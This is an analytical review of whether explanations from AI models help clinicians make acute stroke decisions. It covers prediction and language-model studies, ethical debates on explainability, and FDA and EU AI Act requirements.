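Favourable results can also depend on the quality of the advice tested. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained advice helped clinicians judge sore throats remotely, but all the advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that makes clinicians more willing to follow the model will improve accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. The same explanation could lower accuracy in a hospital where the model is often wrong.

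### What would carry over to a stroke call

Most participants in these studies, like those in the time-pressure experiments, judged images or written cases without a patient present, and none of these studies varied the time available. Some of the findings are still likely to apply to acute stroke because they depend on what the clinician can check, a factor that stroke shares with other fields.

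The explanation most likely to help with an LVO alert is a mark showing where the suspected blockage is. An emergency physician or neurologist who can read an angiogram would go straight to the marked artery and check whether contrast stops there. Similar marks on X-rays helped non-radiologists. For a nurse or physician who cannot read the angiogram, the mark would mostly make the alert more persuasive. Clinicians in Jabbour's study likewise did not recognize the model's errors from its irrelevant highlights.

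Marks and heat maps show what the software has found, so they do little to help clinicians notice a clot it missed. Every wrong suggestion in Kayser's experiment was a false positive, so the experiments offer almost no evidence on missed clots.

Estimating core volume is probably like estimating fetal age. Sonographers do not normally judge age by eye, and a neurologist cannot look at a perfusion map and tell that a core is 28 mL. In both cases the clinician has only a rough estimate of her own, so she moves it strongly towards the model's number, and an explanation based on similar past cases would probably change little. She would learn more from the curves and the quality warnings, which help her judge whether the number is reliable.

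Written explanations would be riskiest where the software is often wrong. In Kayser's study, they reduced accuracy on the 30% of suggestions that were wrong, but gains on the rest made up for it. The harm would matter more at a small hospital where half of all alerts are false, and hardly at all in Andersson's ten hospitals, where about 6% were false. Long explanations could also delay treatment. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which takes about 45 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. If all other work stopped during that time, an early-treated patient could lose about four days of healthy life.

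The SHAP experiment may be the most relevant to predictions of how a stroke patient will recover. Emergency clinicians shifted their judgements towards the model's output more than any other group when it came with a chart and an interpretation, though this subgroup result needs confirming. If it holds, better-explained predictions would have more influence on whether a patient receives thrombectomy, regardless of their accuracy.

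## What have stroke models that give reasons shown?

Most experiments on explanations were done outside stroke care, but stroke researchers have built models that give reasons. Some use hospital records to predict a patient's treatment or recovery and show how much each factor contributed. Others are large language models that assess from a written case whether the patient qualifies for thrombolysis or thrombectomy, sometimes with a justification. Researchers have mostly compared the models' output with past decisions or outcomes. Only one of the studies described here gave a model's reasons to doctors who were choosing a treatment, and those doctors worked from case files.

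### Which patients would another hospital treat?

In *What would other emergency stroke teams do?*, Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2023) used the national stroke audit to study how much of the variation in thrombolysis use between hospitals in England and Wales comes from the patients and how much from the hospitals. They analysed 88,928 patients from 2016 to 2018 who reached one of 132 hospitals within four hours of a known or estimated stroke onset. The share who received thrombolysis ranged from 7% to 49% across hospitals.

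One model combines many small decision trees to predict whether each patient received thrombolysis. The audit data included 83 variables, but a model using ten of them performed as well as one using all 83. Eight of the ten describe the patient, including stroke type, severity, age and whether the onset time was exact. The other two are the hospital and the time from arrival to scan. The model was right for 85% of patients, and its predicted treatment rate for each hospital was off by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

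Pearn and colleagues then calculated SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction. Every prediction started from a baseline 24% chance of treatment. One patient's chance fell to 2.6%, mainly because of a 138-minute wait for a scan and an NIHSS score of only 2. Another's rose to 95.7%, partly because of a scan after 17 minutes and a score of 14. Stroke severity could change the odds of treatment 30-fold, and the hospital could change them 13-fold. With a 13-fold difference in odds, a patient with a 9% chance of treatment at the hospital least likely to treat would have a chance of about 56% at the one most likely to.

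In one of two analyses that separated the effects of hospitals and patients, the researchers trained the model without 10,000 of the patients, then predicted treatment for those 10,000 at every hospital by changing only the hospital's label. The predicted treatment rate ranged from 10% to 45% across hospitals. Because the patients were identical, the whole difference came from what the model had learned about the hospitals.

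In the other analysis, they measured how well each group of inputs accounted for the hospitals' actual rates. The patient inputs explained 36% of the variation, the two hospital inputs 74%, and all ten together 95%. The patient and hospital figures add up to more than 95% because some of the variation is tied to both. According to the introduction to SAMueL-2, the project that continued the work, earlier modelling by the same researchers had attributed about half of the variation to local patients.

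The hospital's share may be too large, because it can include the effects of anything the audit does not record. If one hospital sees more patients with active bleeding or very high blood pressure, it will look reluctant to treat when it is being careful. The effect of scan time is also hard to interpret. The odds of treatment fell nine-fold over the first two hours of waiting for a scan, but staff may rush a patient to the scanner because they already expect to treat. Pearn and colleagues say that their model is not causal, and that the audit data are not enough for a decision-support tool or for reviewing decisions about individual patients.

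### What the comparison offers a clinician

Suppose a neurologist is inclined to refuse thrombolysis, and the model predicts that 110 of the 132 hospitals would give it to this patient. She learns that her refusal would be unusual, which she could hardly find out any other way at the bedside, but not whether the 110 hospitals are right.

What most hospitals would do is a better guide for some patients than for others. Pearn and colleagues defined an ideal candidate as someone with a moderate to severe stroke, an exact onset time, a fast scan and no factor that usually discourages treatment. Half of the stroke units would treat at least 90% of such patients, but some would treat far fewer and are probably missing people who should have the drug. Hospitals disagree much more about mild strokes with an estimated onset time, so the majority is a weaker guide for those patients.

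Allen's team interviewed 19 stroke clinicians about this work, but the clinicians saw an earlier model that had no SHAP values and that its developers called a black box. *Using simulation and machine learning to maximise the benefit of intravenous thrombolysis* (Allen, James and Frost, 2022) describes those interviews more fully. The participants watched a ten-minute video about the modelling and then discussed it. One wanted to know "what would somebody else do". Another at the same hospital expected that a doctor would need a strong argument to refuse treatment if the computer favoured it.

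Others were wary. A doctor at a hospital that used little thrombolysis thought lawyers might get involved if such a tool existed and a patient went untreated. A participant at a hospital that used a lot of thrombolysis said "you'd never base your decision on what the machine said" and saw the tool as a way to improve the service. If these doctors are typical, the comparison might change decisions by making it harder to defend withholding treatment, even if it gave the doctor no new information about the patient. Nobody in the interviews used the tool on a patient, so no treatment decision changed.

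The later project planned to use SHAP values, artificial patient cases, interviews and workshops to win clinicians' acceptance. *What is the SAMueL-2 project?*, by PenARC, the English research collaboration that supports the project, describes a web app that lets hospitals compare which patients they would treat. It does not report any change in clinicians' decisions. The University of Exeter's *Using AI and machine learning to improve stroke outcomes* describes the project as helping doctors identify the patients most likely to benefit. The 2023 model cannot identify those patients because it predicts which patients doctors treat.

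*Development of a computerised decision aid for thrombolysis in acute stroke care* describes a feasibility study in which 19 stroke physicians and specialist nurses at three English units had a thrombolysis aid called COMPASS on tablets during live care for six months. They chose when to use it, either to reach a decision or to explain the drug's risks and benefits to patients and relatives. The researchers tracked its use through forms, interviews and computer logs. A similar study of the hospital comparison could record what the doctor intended to do before she saw the other hospitals' predicted choices.

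### Why a factor's contribution is not a treatment effect

Models that predict recovery after thrombectomy seem closer to what a stroke team needs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Modeling for Ischemic Stroke Outcome Prediction*, Jabal, Joly and colleagues (2022) trained one on 293 thrombectomy patients from two academic centres, 101 of whom were independent after three months. It uses only information available before the procedure. When one patient recovers independence and another does not, the model gives the first a higher chance about 84% of the time (the area under the curve, or AUC). Its most important inputs include age, NIHSS score, the side of the clot, brain shrinkage and an automated ASPECTS. Two of the seven authors worked for Brainomix, whose software measured the scans.

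Petrović, Broggi and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of In-Hospital Mortality after Thrombectomy in Anterior Circulation Large Vessel Occlusion*, predicted death in hospital among 602 patients treated in Salzburg, 133 of whom died. Their pre-procedure model had an AUC of 0.79, and the NIHSS score influenced it most. They randomly discarded survivors from the data until there were as many survivors as deaths. Without a correction, the model will overstate the risk, and a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would really have about a 22% chance of dying.

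Every patient in both studies had thrombectomy, and that limits what the models can show. Let p₁(x) be the chance of a good outcome for a patient with characteristics x who has the procedure, and p₀(x) the chance for the same patient without it:

benefit(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

A model trained only on treated patients estimates p₁. SHAP then divides the difference between this patient's p₁ and the average p₁ among her characteristics. Even if those shares are accurate, they contain no information about p₀, so they don't show how much treatment would benefit her.

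The large-core trials show that a patient's predicted outcome can be a poor guide to how much thrombectomy will help. After thrombectomy, patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 were about 30 percentage points less likely to become independent than those with smaller cores, so a model trained on treated patients would show a low score lowering the predicted chance of independence. But thrombectomy raised these patients' chance by 12 points over medical treatment alone. A hypothetical patient with a mild deficit might have an 80% chance with thrombectomy and 76% without it. The model would rank her far higher, although she gains only a third as much.

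The 71-year-old woman who cannot speak or move her right arm has a clot on the left. In Jabal's data, 28% of patients with a left-sided clot became independent, compared with 42% of those with a right-sided clot, so her chart might list the side of the clot as a reason for a poor prediction. Damage to the left side of the brain often takes away speech, which makes independence harder to regain with or without thrombectomy. The chart is not evidence that removing a clot from the left side helps less.

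Selection distorts the shares further. Doctors offered thrombectomy to patients they expected to do well, so a 90-year-old in the data was probably fitter than most people that age. Following the model could also make it look more accurate than it is. If a hospital withheld thrombectomy from patients with poor predictions, many would do badly, and their outcomes would seem to confirm the predictions.

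Petrović and colleagues suggest that their model could identify patients "less likely to benefit from recanalization", but their data cannot support that use. An accurate estimate of the risk of death could still help a team prepare a family or plan care after the procedure. Jabal and colleagues present their model as decision support for thrombectomy. Neither group reported showing its model to clinicians who were making decisions, so neither study shows whether the model's reasons would change a decision.

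### Estimating the benefit of thrombolysis from records

Researchers can use a registry that includes untreated patients to estimate a patient's chances with and without treatment, if they can account for how doctors chose whom to treat. Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome*, using data on 168,347 ischemic stroke patients from 118 hospitals in England and Wales, of whom 34,831 received thrombolysis. They measured outcomes at discharge on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and counted a score of 0 or 1 as excellent.

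Treated patients tend to have worse strokes than untreated ones. In the wider audit, their median NIHSS score was 9, compared with 4 for everyone else. This can make the drug look almost ineffective in a simple comparison, where 35% of treated patients and 33% of untreated ones had an excellent outcome. The researchers therefore drew a diagram of which factors influence the decision to treat and which influence recovery. They gave the model the time to thrombolysis and the six factors they judged to affect both treatment and recovery, including severity, age, earlier disability and the hospital.

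For each treated patient in the test data, they then changed the record to show no thrombolysis and left everything else alone. The difference between the two SHAP values for thrombolysis was their estimate of what the drug had contributed. They fitted a line through these estimates:

change in log odds of an excellent outcome = 0.901 − 0.0027 × minutes from onset to treatment

If given at onset, which is a theoretical limit, the drug would multiply the odds of an excellent outcome by about 2.5. At 150 minutes it would multiply them by about 1.6, raising a one-in-three chance to roughly 45%. The estimated benefit reaches zero at 328 minutes. A meta-analysis of the randomized trials gave similar values, with an odds ratio of 2.0 at onset and no effect after 378 minutes.

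The best reason to believe the model is that it agrees with the trials. The confidence interval for the starting value, 0.888 to 0.915, is a poor reason to believe it, because it describes how closely a line fits the model's own output. It doesn't account for the possibility that treated and untreated patients differed in ways the audit did not record. Pearn and colleagues acknowledge that risk, and that nobody outside their team had checked the diagram. They also excluded patients who went on to thrombectomy.

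For patients treated more than about 155 minutes after stroke onset, the drug's typical contribution to survival turned slightly negative, while its contribution to a good recovery stayed positive. A clinician who saw only the chance of an excellent outcome would miss this trade-off, which a family might weigh differently from a doctor.

The model is easiest to trust for patients like those in the trials, but clinicians need most help with the others. Pearn and colleagues say that mild strokes, where researchers dispute whether the drug is worthwhile, need closer study using further methods for separating cause from association. *Stroke Audit Machine Learning (SAMueL-2) (2024)*, a summary of the wider project, reports that benefit varies between patients in ways a simple drug label cannot capture. It also predicts better outcomes overall for teams that are more willing to treat. At UPMC,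 an American health system, researchers are combining trial evidence with causal inference to estimate how individual stroke patients will respond to treatment. The 2026 registry study did not test its model on clinicians, so it offers no evidence that the estimates changed anyone's decision.

### Language models that recommend a treatment

A language model can work from an ordinary radiology report and answer in sentences, so it may seem to solve the problem of opacity. In the first of these studies, *Large Language Models–Supported Thrombectomy Decision-Making in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Kottlors, Hahnfeldt and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3, the German radiology reports of 100 stroke patients in Cologne, along with each patient's age, NIHSS score, symptoms and time since onset. They asked for a yes or no on whether thrombectomy was indicated, but did not ask for reasons.

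Kottlors and colleagues tested a model on 100 patients, half of whom experts had judged to need thrombectomy. The model recommended the procedure for 40 of those 50 and wrongly recommended it for two of the others. Radiologists had already read the scans and described their findings, which is much of the work in an emergency. The researchers propose running such a model in the background to alert an experienced colleague when a junior doctor's report suggests thrombectomy. In this sample, it would have raised no alert for one eligible patient in five. They acknowledge that nobody can trace how the model reached its answers.

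*Evaluating Accuracy and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, tested models that set out their reasoning. Researchers gave 80 written cases from two stroke centres to DeepSeek R1, OpenAI o3 mini, Gemini 2.0 and LLaMA 3.3, and to two neurologists and four neuroradiologists. DeepSeek R1 matched the hospitals' actual thrombectomy decisions in 87% of cases, compared with 84% for the neuroradiologists and 81% for the neurologists. For thrombolysis, it matched the decisions in 78% of cases, compared with 76% for the neuroradiologists and 80% for the neurologists.

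The preprint concludes that language models can match or exceed expert clinicians. It is fair to say the models matched the experts, but their three-point lead on 80 cases is a difference of two or three patients. The comparison also marks an expert wrong for disagreeing with what the hospital did, even when the disagreement is reasonable. The experts never saw the models' answers, so they could not change their minds in response.

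*Large language models for neurology*, a review, describes how Song and colleagues adapted a smaller model to stroke using data from 1,885 people. From plain CT scans and clinical notes, the model screened patients for thrombolysis with 89.4% accuracy but identified LVOs with only 80% accuracy. The review does not assess any reasons the model gave.

The largest study is *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation (2026)*, from Shanghai. In its framework, one component summarizes the case, another makes the model work through four diagnostic steps, and a third restricts the answer to thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical treatment or a condition other than ischemic stroke. Across 1,920 cases from two hospitals and published reports, the framework raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 68.5% to 83.0%. In a separate analysis, making models write out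 the diagnostic steps improved their treatment recommendations by about six percentage points on average, so written reasoning can improve a recommendation even if no doctor reads it.

| Study | Accuracy of the model alone | What researchers checked about the reasons | Clinicians who saw the output before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kottlors and colleagues | 88%, thrombectomy | Nothing, because they asked for yes or no | None |
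| *Evaluating Accuracy and Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* | 87%, thrombectomy; 78%, thrombolysis (DeepSeek R1) | The kinds of error the models made | None |
| *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* | 83%, choice of treatment (DeepSeek R1) | Invented and omitted content | 12 physicians |

Stronger language models have appeared since these studies, so their accuracy figures are probably out of date. The studies are more useful for how they assessed the written reasons.

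### Did sound reasons go with right answers?

The 2025 preprint examined the reasoning behind the models' mistakes. Most of the thrombectomy errors were clinically reasonable recommendations that differed from what the hospital had done, while most of the thrombolysis errors broke guidelines. If a model recommends thrombolysis and its justification doesn't account for the patient's anticoagulant, a doctor can spot the error by checking the text against the guideline. With a borderline thrombectomy, she may find nothing wrong with the argument and still be unsure whether to follow it.

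An analysis of errors cannot show how often a model reaches the right answer for bad reasons. The Shanghai researchers came closer to measuring this by checking the output for invented content (which they called hallucination) and omissions. With their framework, the average rate of invented content across the models fell from 33.6% to 20.6% of cases, and that of omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. DeepSeek R1 did best, with 10.9% for invented content and 14.7% for omissions.

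The researchers call these rates relatively low and possibly acceptable for decision support, but even the best model invented something in about one case in nine. The danger depends on how often this happened alongside wrong recommendations rather than right ones, which the study does not report. DeepSeek R1 was wrong in 17% of cases. If the flaws were concentrated in those cases, a faulty justification would be a useful warning, but if they were spread across right answers, a careful doctor would sometimes reject good advice. The study gives an example of invented content leading to a wrong recommendation, but one case cannot show how the flaws were distributed.

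Like other explanations, a justification may not describe how the model arrived at its recommendation, even if it is accurate. By checking the facts, the doctor can learn whether the argument holds for her patient, but not whether the model will handle the next patient the same way.

### The one test with physicians

The Shanghai researchers also tested their system with 12 physicians, including junior doctors and doctors from outside stroke medicine. The physicians judged case files from 161 new patients, and the researchers randomly chose which files included the model's recommendation and reasoning. Physicians chose the same treatment as the hospital's multidisciplinary team in 73.1% of decisions without the model and 88.6% with it. Agreement rose most among junior non-specialists, from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the increase among experts could be due to chance.

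The unaided scores are weaker than they appear, because a physician who always chose standard medical treatment would have scored 70%. The team had chosen it for 112 of the 161 patients. The junior non-specialists scored below 70% on their own, which suggests that they proposed reperfusion for patients who did not get it or missed patients who did. The published accuracy figures do not show which.

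The description of the design is also unclear. It states that a single physician evaluated each case once, which would give 161 decisions. The odds of a correct choice were 2.86 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.27 to 3.60). An interval that narrow needs about 2,000 decisions, roughly what 12 physicians would produce if each judged every case. With 161 decisions, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 6.7. The model probably helped either way, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the published interval implies.

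Physicians never judged a patient alone and then reconsidered after seeing the output within the same reading. The study therefore cannot show which decisions the model changed, although the higher scores suggest that it influenced many. The study also does not report how often physicians followed a wrong recommendation. The recommendation and its reasons always appeared together, so the gain may have come entirely from the recommendation. Physicians rated the usefulness of the reasoning 3.8 out of 5 on average. They worked from complete case files, because the researchers had excluded patients with missing information, and no patient was waiting for treatment.

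## Must a stroke model be explainable, ethically or legally?

Explanations rarely improved clinicians' decisions in experiments. A hospital might still owe its patients an explainable model, just as a surgeon owes them an honest account of an operation's risks whether or not it changes their choice. The law might also require explainability.

Ethicists, clinicians and lawyers have not settled whether medical AI must be explainable to be ethical. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explainability and found no consensus, and no trend over the six years covered. They call a model a black box if neither the patient nor the people treating her can understand why it reached its result.

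Whether a stroke model must be explainable may depend on what it outputs. If a model flags a suspected LVO on the angiogram of the 71-year-old woman who cannot speak or move her right arm, the neurologist who gets the alert by phone can open the scan and see within seconds whether contrast stops in M1. If a model instead gives the same woman a 16% chance of living independently after thrombectomy, nobody can check that figure before treating her, and her recovery will not show whether it was right.

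### Responsibility, disagreement and consent

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), some of whom later interviewed stroke survivors and professionals, make a broad case for explanation in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Clinicians are responsible for their decisions, so when they disagree with the software they need a way to work out who is mistaken. Otherwise they may practise defensive medicine, following the software to avoid having to justify overruling it. Patients also need to understand how the software contributed in order to give informed consent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and would add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

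In the alert case, the angiogram meets all these needs. A neurologist who doubts the alert can follow the artery, show the husband where the clot is, and later defend her decision with the same images. It makes little difference to this patient whether the network responded to missing contrast or to something irrelevant. But the scan protects the patient only if someone who can read it opens it, whether or not an alert arrives.

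The argument is stronger for the prediction. Suppose the husband asks whether the model took into account that his wife was running a business until this morning. If the neurologist cannot see which facts the model used, she cannot answer him or tell whether the 16% already reflects his wife's good health. A list of the model's inputs and a description of the patients in its training data would be enough for her to do both. She would not need to know how the network combined the inputs, so the argument supports a narrower demand than full explainability.

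Opponents reply that consent has never depended on knowing a mechanism. A patient who takes lithium needs to know its likely benefits and side effects, but not how it works, which doctors themselves do not fully understand. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors routinely treat patients whose illness has no known cause or was diagnosed by ruling out everything else. They found no concern about consent for these patients in the literature they reviewed. They also cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

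That reply is persuasive, but the 16% is still not enough for consent, because the patient, or the person speaking for her, needs to know what each option offers and the 16% covers only thrombectomy. Explaining that figure would not provide one for the alternative.

Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. If a clinician has other evidence about the patient, she can weigh the output against it and explain her own reasoning. If she has none, she could not assess an explanation either, and would be relying on the tool's track record anyway. The second claim is too strong. A neurologist with no estimate of her own may still notice from an explanation that the model used a wrong input, such as treating the patient as disabled before the stroke when the patient was not.

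### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to attaching explanations to opaque models at all. She argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model it describes, because one that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. A doctor cannot tell whether the two differ for a particular patient. Rudin therefore wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that this usually sacrifices little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure.

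Doctors who can read a model's rules might catch misleading ones. One model of pneumonia severity treated asthma as protective because hospitals had given asthmatic patients such aggressive intensive care that fewer of them did badly. A doctor who could read that rule would know not to send asthmatic patients home because of it. The philosopher Alex London replies that the model correctly described outcomes under existing care, and that data on treatments would have removed the odd rule. He may be right about the cause, but someone has to notice the rule before looking for the missing data.

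Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical objection to requiring explainability. If E is the set of explainable models and M the set of all models, E is part of M, so:

best performance in E ≤ best performance in M

The inequality is true, but the two sides can be equal, which is enough for Rudin's argument. It also compares the best models that could exist, whereas a hospital buys a model that a company trained on the patient data it had. When trained on a few hundred patients, a simpler model may work better at other hospitals because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the data. Blackman and Veerapen accept that a particular explainable model can outperform a particular opaque one, and that is the comparison a hospital makes.

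Rudin's advice to use interpretable models does little to improve the alert, because RAPID CTA's readable rule missed the same M2 clots as a product built on neural networks. Her argument applies better to outcome prediction, where models often start from a short list of facts and a neurologist can add up a score such as ASTRAL by hand. If a point score predicts about as well as an opaque model, a hospital has little reason to prefer the opaque one. With the point score, a neurologist could also see whether treatment was among the inputs.

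### Reliability without reasons

London defends opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) on the grounds that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine" (quoted in Blackman and Veerapen). Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If doctors choose a less accurate test because they can explain it, they will miss the diagnosis in some patients.

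Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that relying on an opaque model could be justified if its process usually produces correct results. They would judge this by how thoroughly developers have tested it, how stable it is when conditions change, its past record and expert knowledge of the field. But even when an output is reliable, they think doctors still have to use professional judgment and the patient's values to decide on an acceptable course of action.

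Critics answer that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. An eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists during development could not grade many images in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Stroke software has the same problem, since the sensitivity of a single product varied widely between studies. Blackman and Veerapen respond that developers can disclose their training data and test results without explaining individual outputs, and that explainable models can also fail in new places. Both points are fair, but they make London's standard harder to meet because the evidence has to come from hospitals like the ones where clinicians will use the model, with similar patients.

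The alert can meet that standard because a hospital can compare alerts with expert readings of its own angiograms, and a neurologist can check each alert she receives.

Stroke models' predictions have not met the standard of evidence expected of drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium because trials compared patients who took it with patients who did not. An equivalent trial of an outcome model would compare patients whose teams saw its predictions with patients whose teams did not. Studies of the thrombectomy models by Jabal, Petrović and their colleagues have shown only that the models can rank treated patients. Anyone who takes reliability seriously should therefore not use such a model to choose treatment, even if it explained its predictions perfectly.

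### Can today's explanations justify a single decision?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors find faults across many cases, but deny that they can justify one output for one patient. Heat maps, for instance, leave the reader to infer the reason for the output. They would prefer hospitals to rely on thorough validation. Their argument is consistent with later experiments in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

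This criticism does not apply to a box drawn around M1, because the neurologist uses the box to find the location and then judges the artery herself. When a chart attributes 17 points of a poor prognosis to the NIHSS score, she can confirm that the score is 16, but no scan or examination would show her whether 17 points is the right amount.

The criticism does not apply to models that people can read from the start, since their working is the explanation. It also does not show that complex models are impossible to explain. Some writers claim they are, because any explanation simplifies. Blackman and Veerapen reject this claim because all medical science simplifies. They build on a comparison with the ideal gas law, which leaves out much of how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. However, physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure, while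 clinicians have no similar guide to when a heat map is misleading.

### Opaque software is not the same as automated decisions

Blackman and Veerapen's most useful point is that many arguments for explainability don't apply to software that a clinician consults as one source among several. Some of these arguments assume that the software decides alone, and others that the clinician uses nothing else. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that arguments from fair procedure and European fundamental rights do count against black boxes that act autonomously, but are unconvincing when a clinician considers the output along with everything else she knows. The objection would apply to software that cancelled a patient's transfer by itself, but not to an alert that prompted a neurologist to open the angiogram.

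The distinction is sound, but it depends on how the clinician works. In one of the puzzle experiments, time pressure made people follow bad advice more often. A neurologist who has a few minutes, no estimate of her own and a screen showing 16% may be making the decision in name only. With the alert, she can judge the artery herself, and if she does, she has real control over the decision.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that clinicians can use opaque advice responsibly, and they compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them without being bound by them. The stroke guideline, however, grades each recommendation, so a neurologist can see that the support for treating a patient with an ASPECTS of 2 is weaker than for one with an ASPECTS of 8. If a model gives her only a figure of 16%, she can't tell how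 well supported it is. Blackman and Veerapen reject another popular comparison, with MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret the images do understand the physics.

### What the FDA requires

American law uses a clinician's ability to review the software's reasoning mainly to decide which software the FDA regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

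1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that the maker state in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and on what data. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its method is proprietary. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up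 after a mammogram fails partly because the clinician cannot learn which key variables influenced its suggestions.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition however well it explains its output. The FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output, and that automation bias increases when they cannot consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version tied this limit to the third condition, and that the agency's overall approach has not changed. The law firm adds that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", but the agency's own examples leave little doubt that stroke decisions qualify.

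| Stroke software in the FDA's examples | Why the FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Distinguishes ischemic from hemorrhagic stroke on images | It analyses a medical image and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke from patient information and raises an alarm | It gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision |
| Applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report of a head CT to identify whether to start a drug | It gives a specific treatment output and supports a time-critical decision |
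| Uses a radiologist's findings and admission data to indicate whether to transfer the patient | It gives a specific, time-critical output |

In the last two examples, a radiologist has already read the scan, and the software does not have to contain a neural network. A program that added up a published point score and displayed every step would still be a device if its output were an instruction to an emergency physician to transfer the patient.

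Whether the FDA regulates an outcome prediction could depend partly on when and how clinicians use it. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if clinicians use it for planning beforehand. It does intend to regulate software that predicts death in hospital to guide immediate escalation of care. By analogy, a model that predicts independence at three months would be a device if a stroke team used it to decide about thrombectomy. The same model might not be regulated if clinicians used it on a rehabilitation ward a week later, provided it analysed no images.

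Opaque software can be sold legally as a regulated device. LVO alerts are devices because they analyse images, whatever they display, and the FDA has cleared many that do not explain individual results. The agency's 2022 letter on triage software did not change that. Before time-critical software is sold, the FDA reviews evidence of its performance, partly because it does not expect clinicians to have time to question the output.

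### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on the people who use the software. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by an outside body. Most software that informs stroke treatment should fall into this class.

Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could create risks. Makers must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so not every model has to explain its outputs. An LVO alert could probably comply without marking the clot if its maker stated clearly which arteries it covers and how often it misses occlusions. Users could hardly interpret the 16% prediction without knowing that it was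 based only on patients who had thrombectomy.

Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who cannot read an angiogram could not provide this oversight for an LVO alert.

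None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, largely because the technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened a duty that already covers hospitals, which must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

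The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Duties for the listed uses start earlier, on 2 December 2027, and people affected by certain decisions based on listed systems can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. It is unclear whether the list covers software that alerts a stroke team to a scan rather than ranking patients.

The duties for devices could still shrink before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would have exempted AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The July amendment did not adopt that change, and Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the requirements still apply directly. But the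 amendment lets the Commission limit individual requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

The European Parliament's health committee has since backed removing requirements that appear in both laws, while keeping rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in health institutions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's position is not yet law. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in testing.

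European data protection law gives less guidance on the two cases. The publications that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed disagree about whether the law grants a right to an explanation, partly because the clearest wording is in a non-binding introductory passage. The rights at issue mainly concern automated decisions, which do not include a neurologist's own decision after reading the angiogram.

### Who answers for following or overriding an output

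No published court ruling appears to concern a stroke team that followed or overrode an AI output, so discussion of liability relies mostly on general negligence principles. One worry is that an opaque model exposes doctors to liability whichever way they decide, because they cannot show why a wrong output they followed seemed reasonable, or what they thought was wrong with a correct one they rejected.

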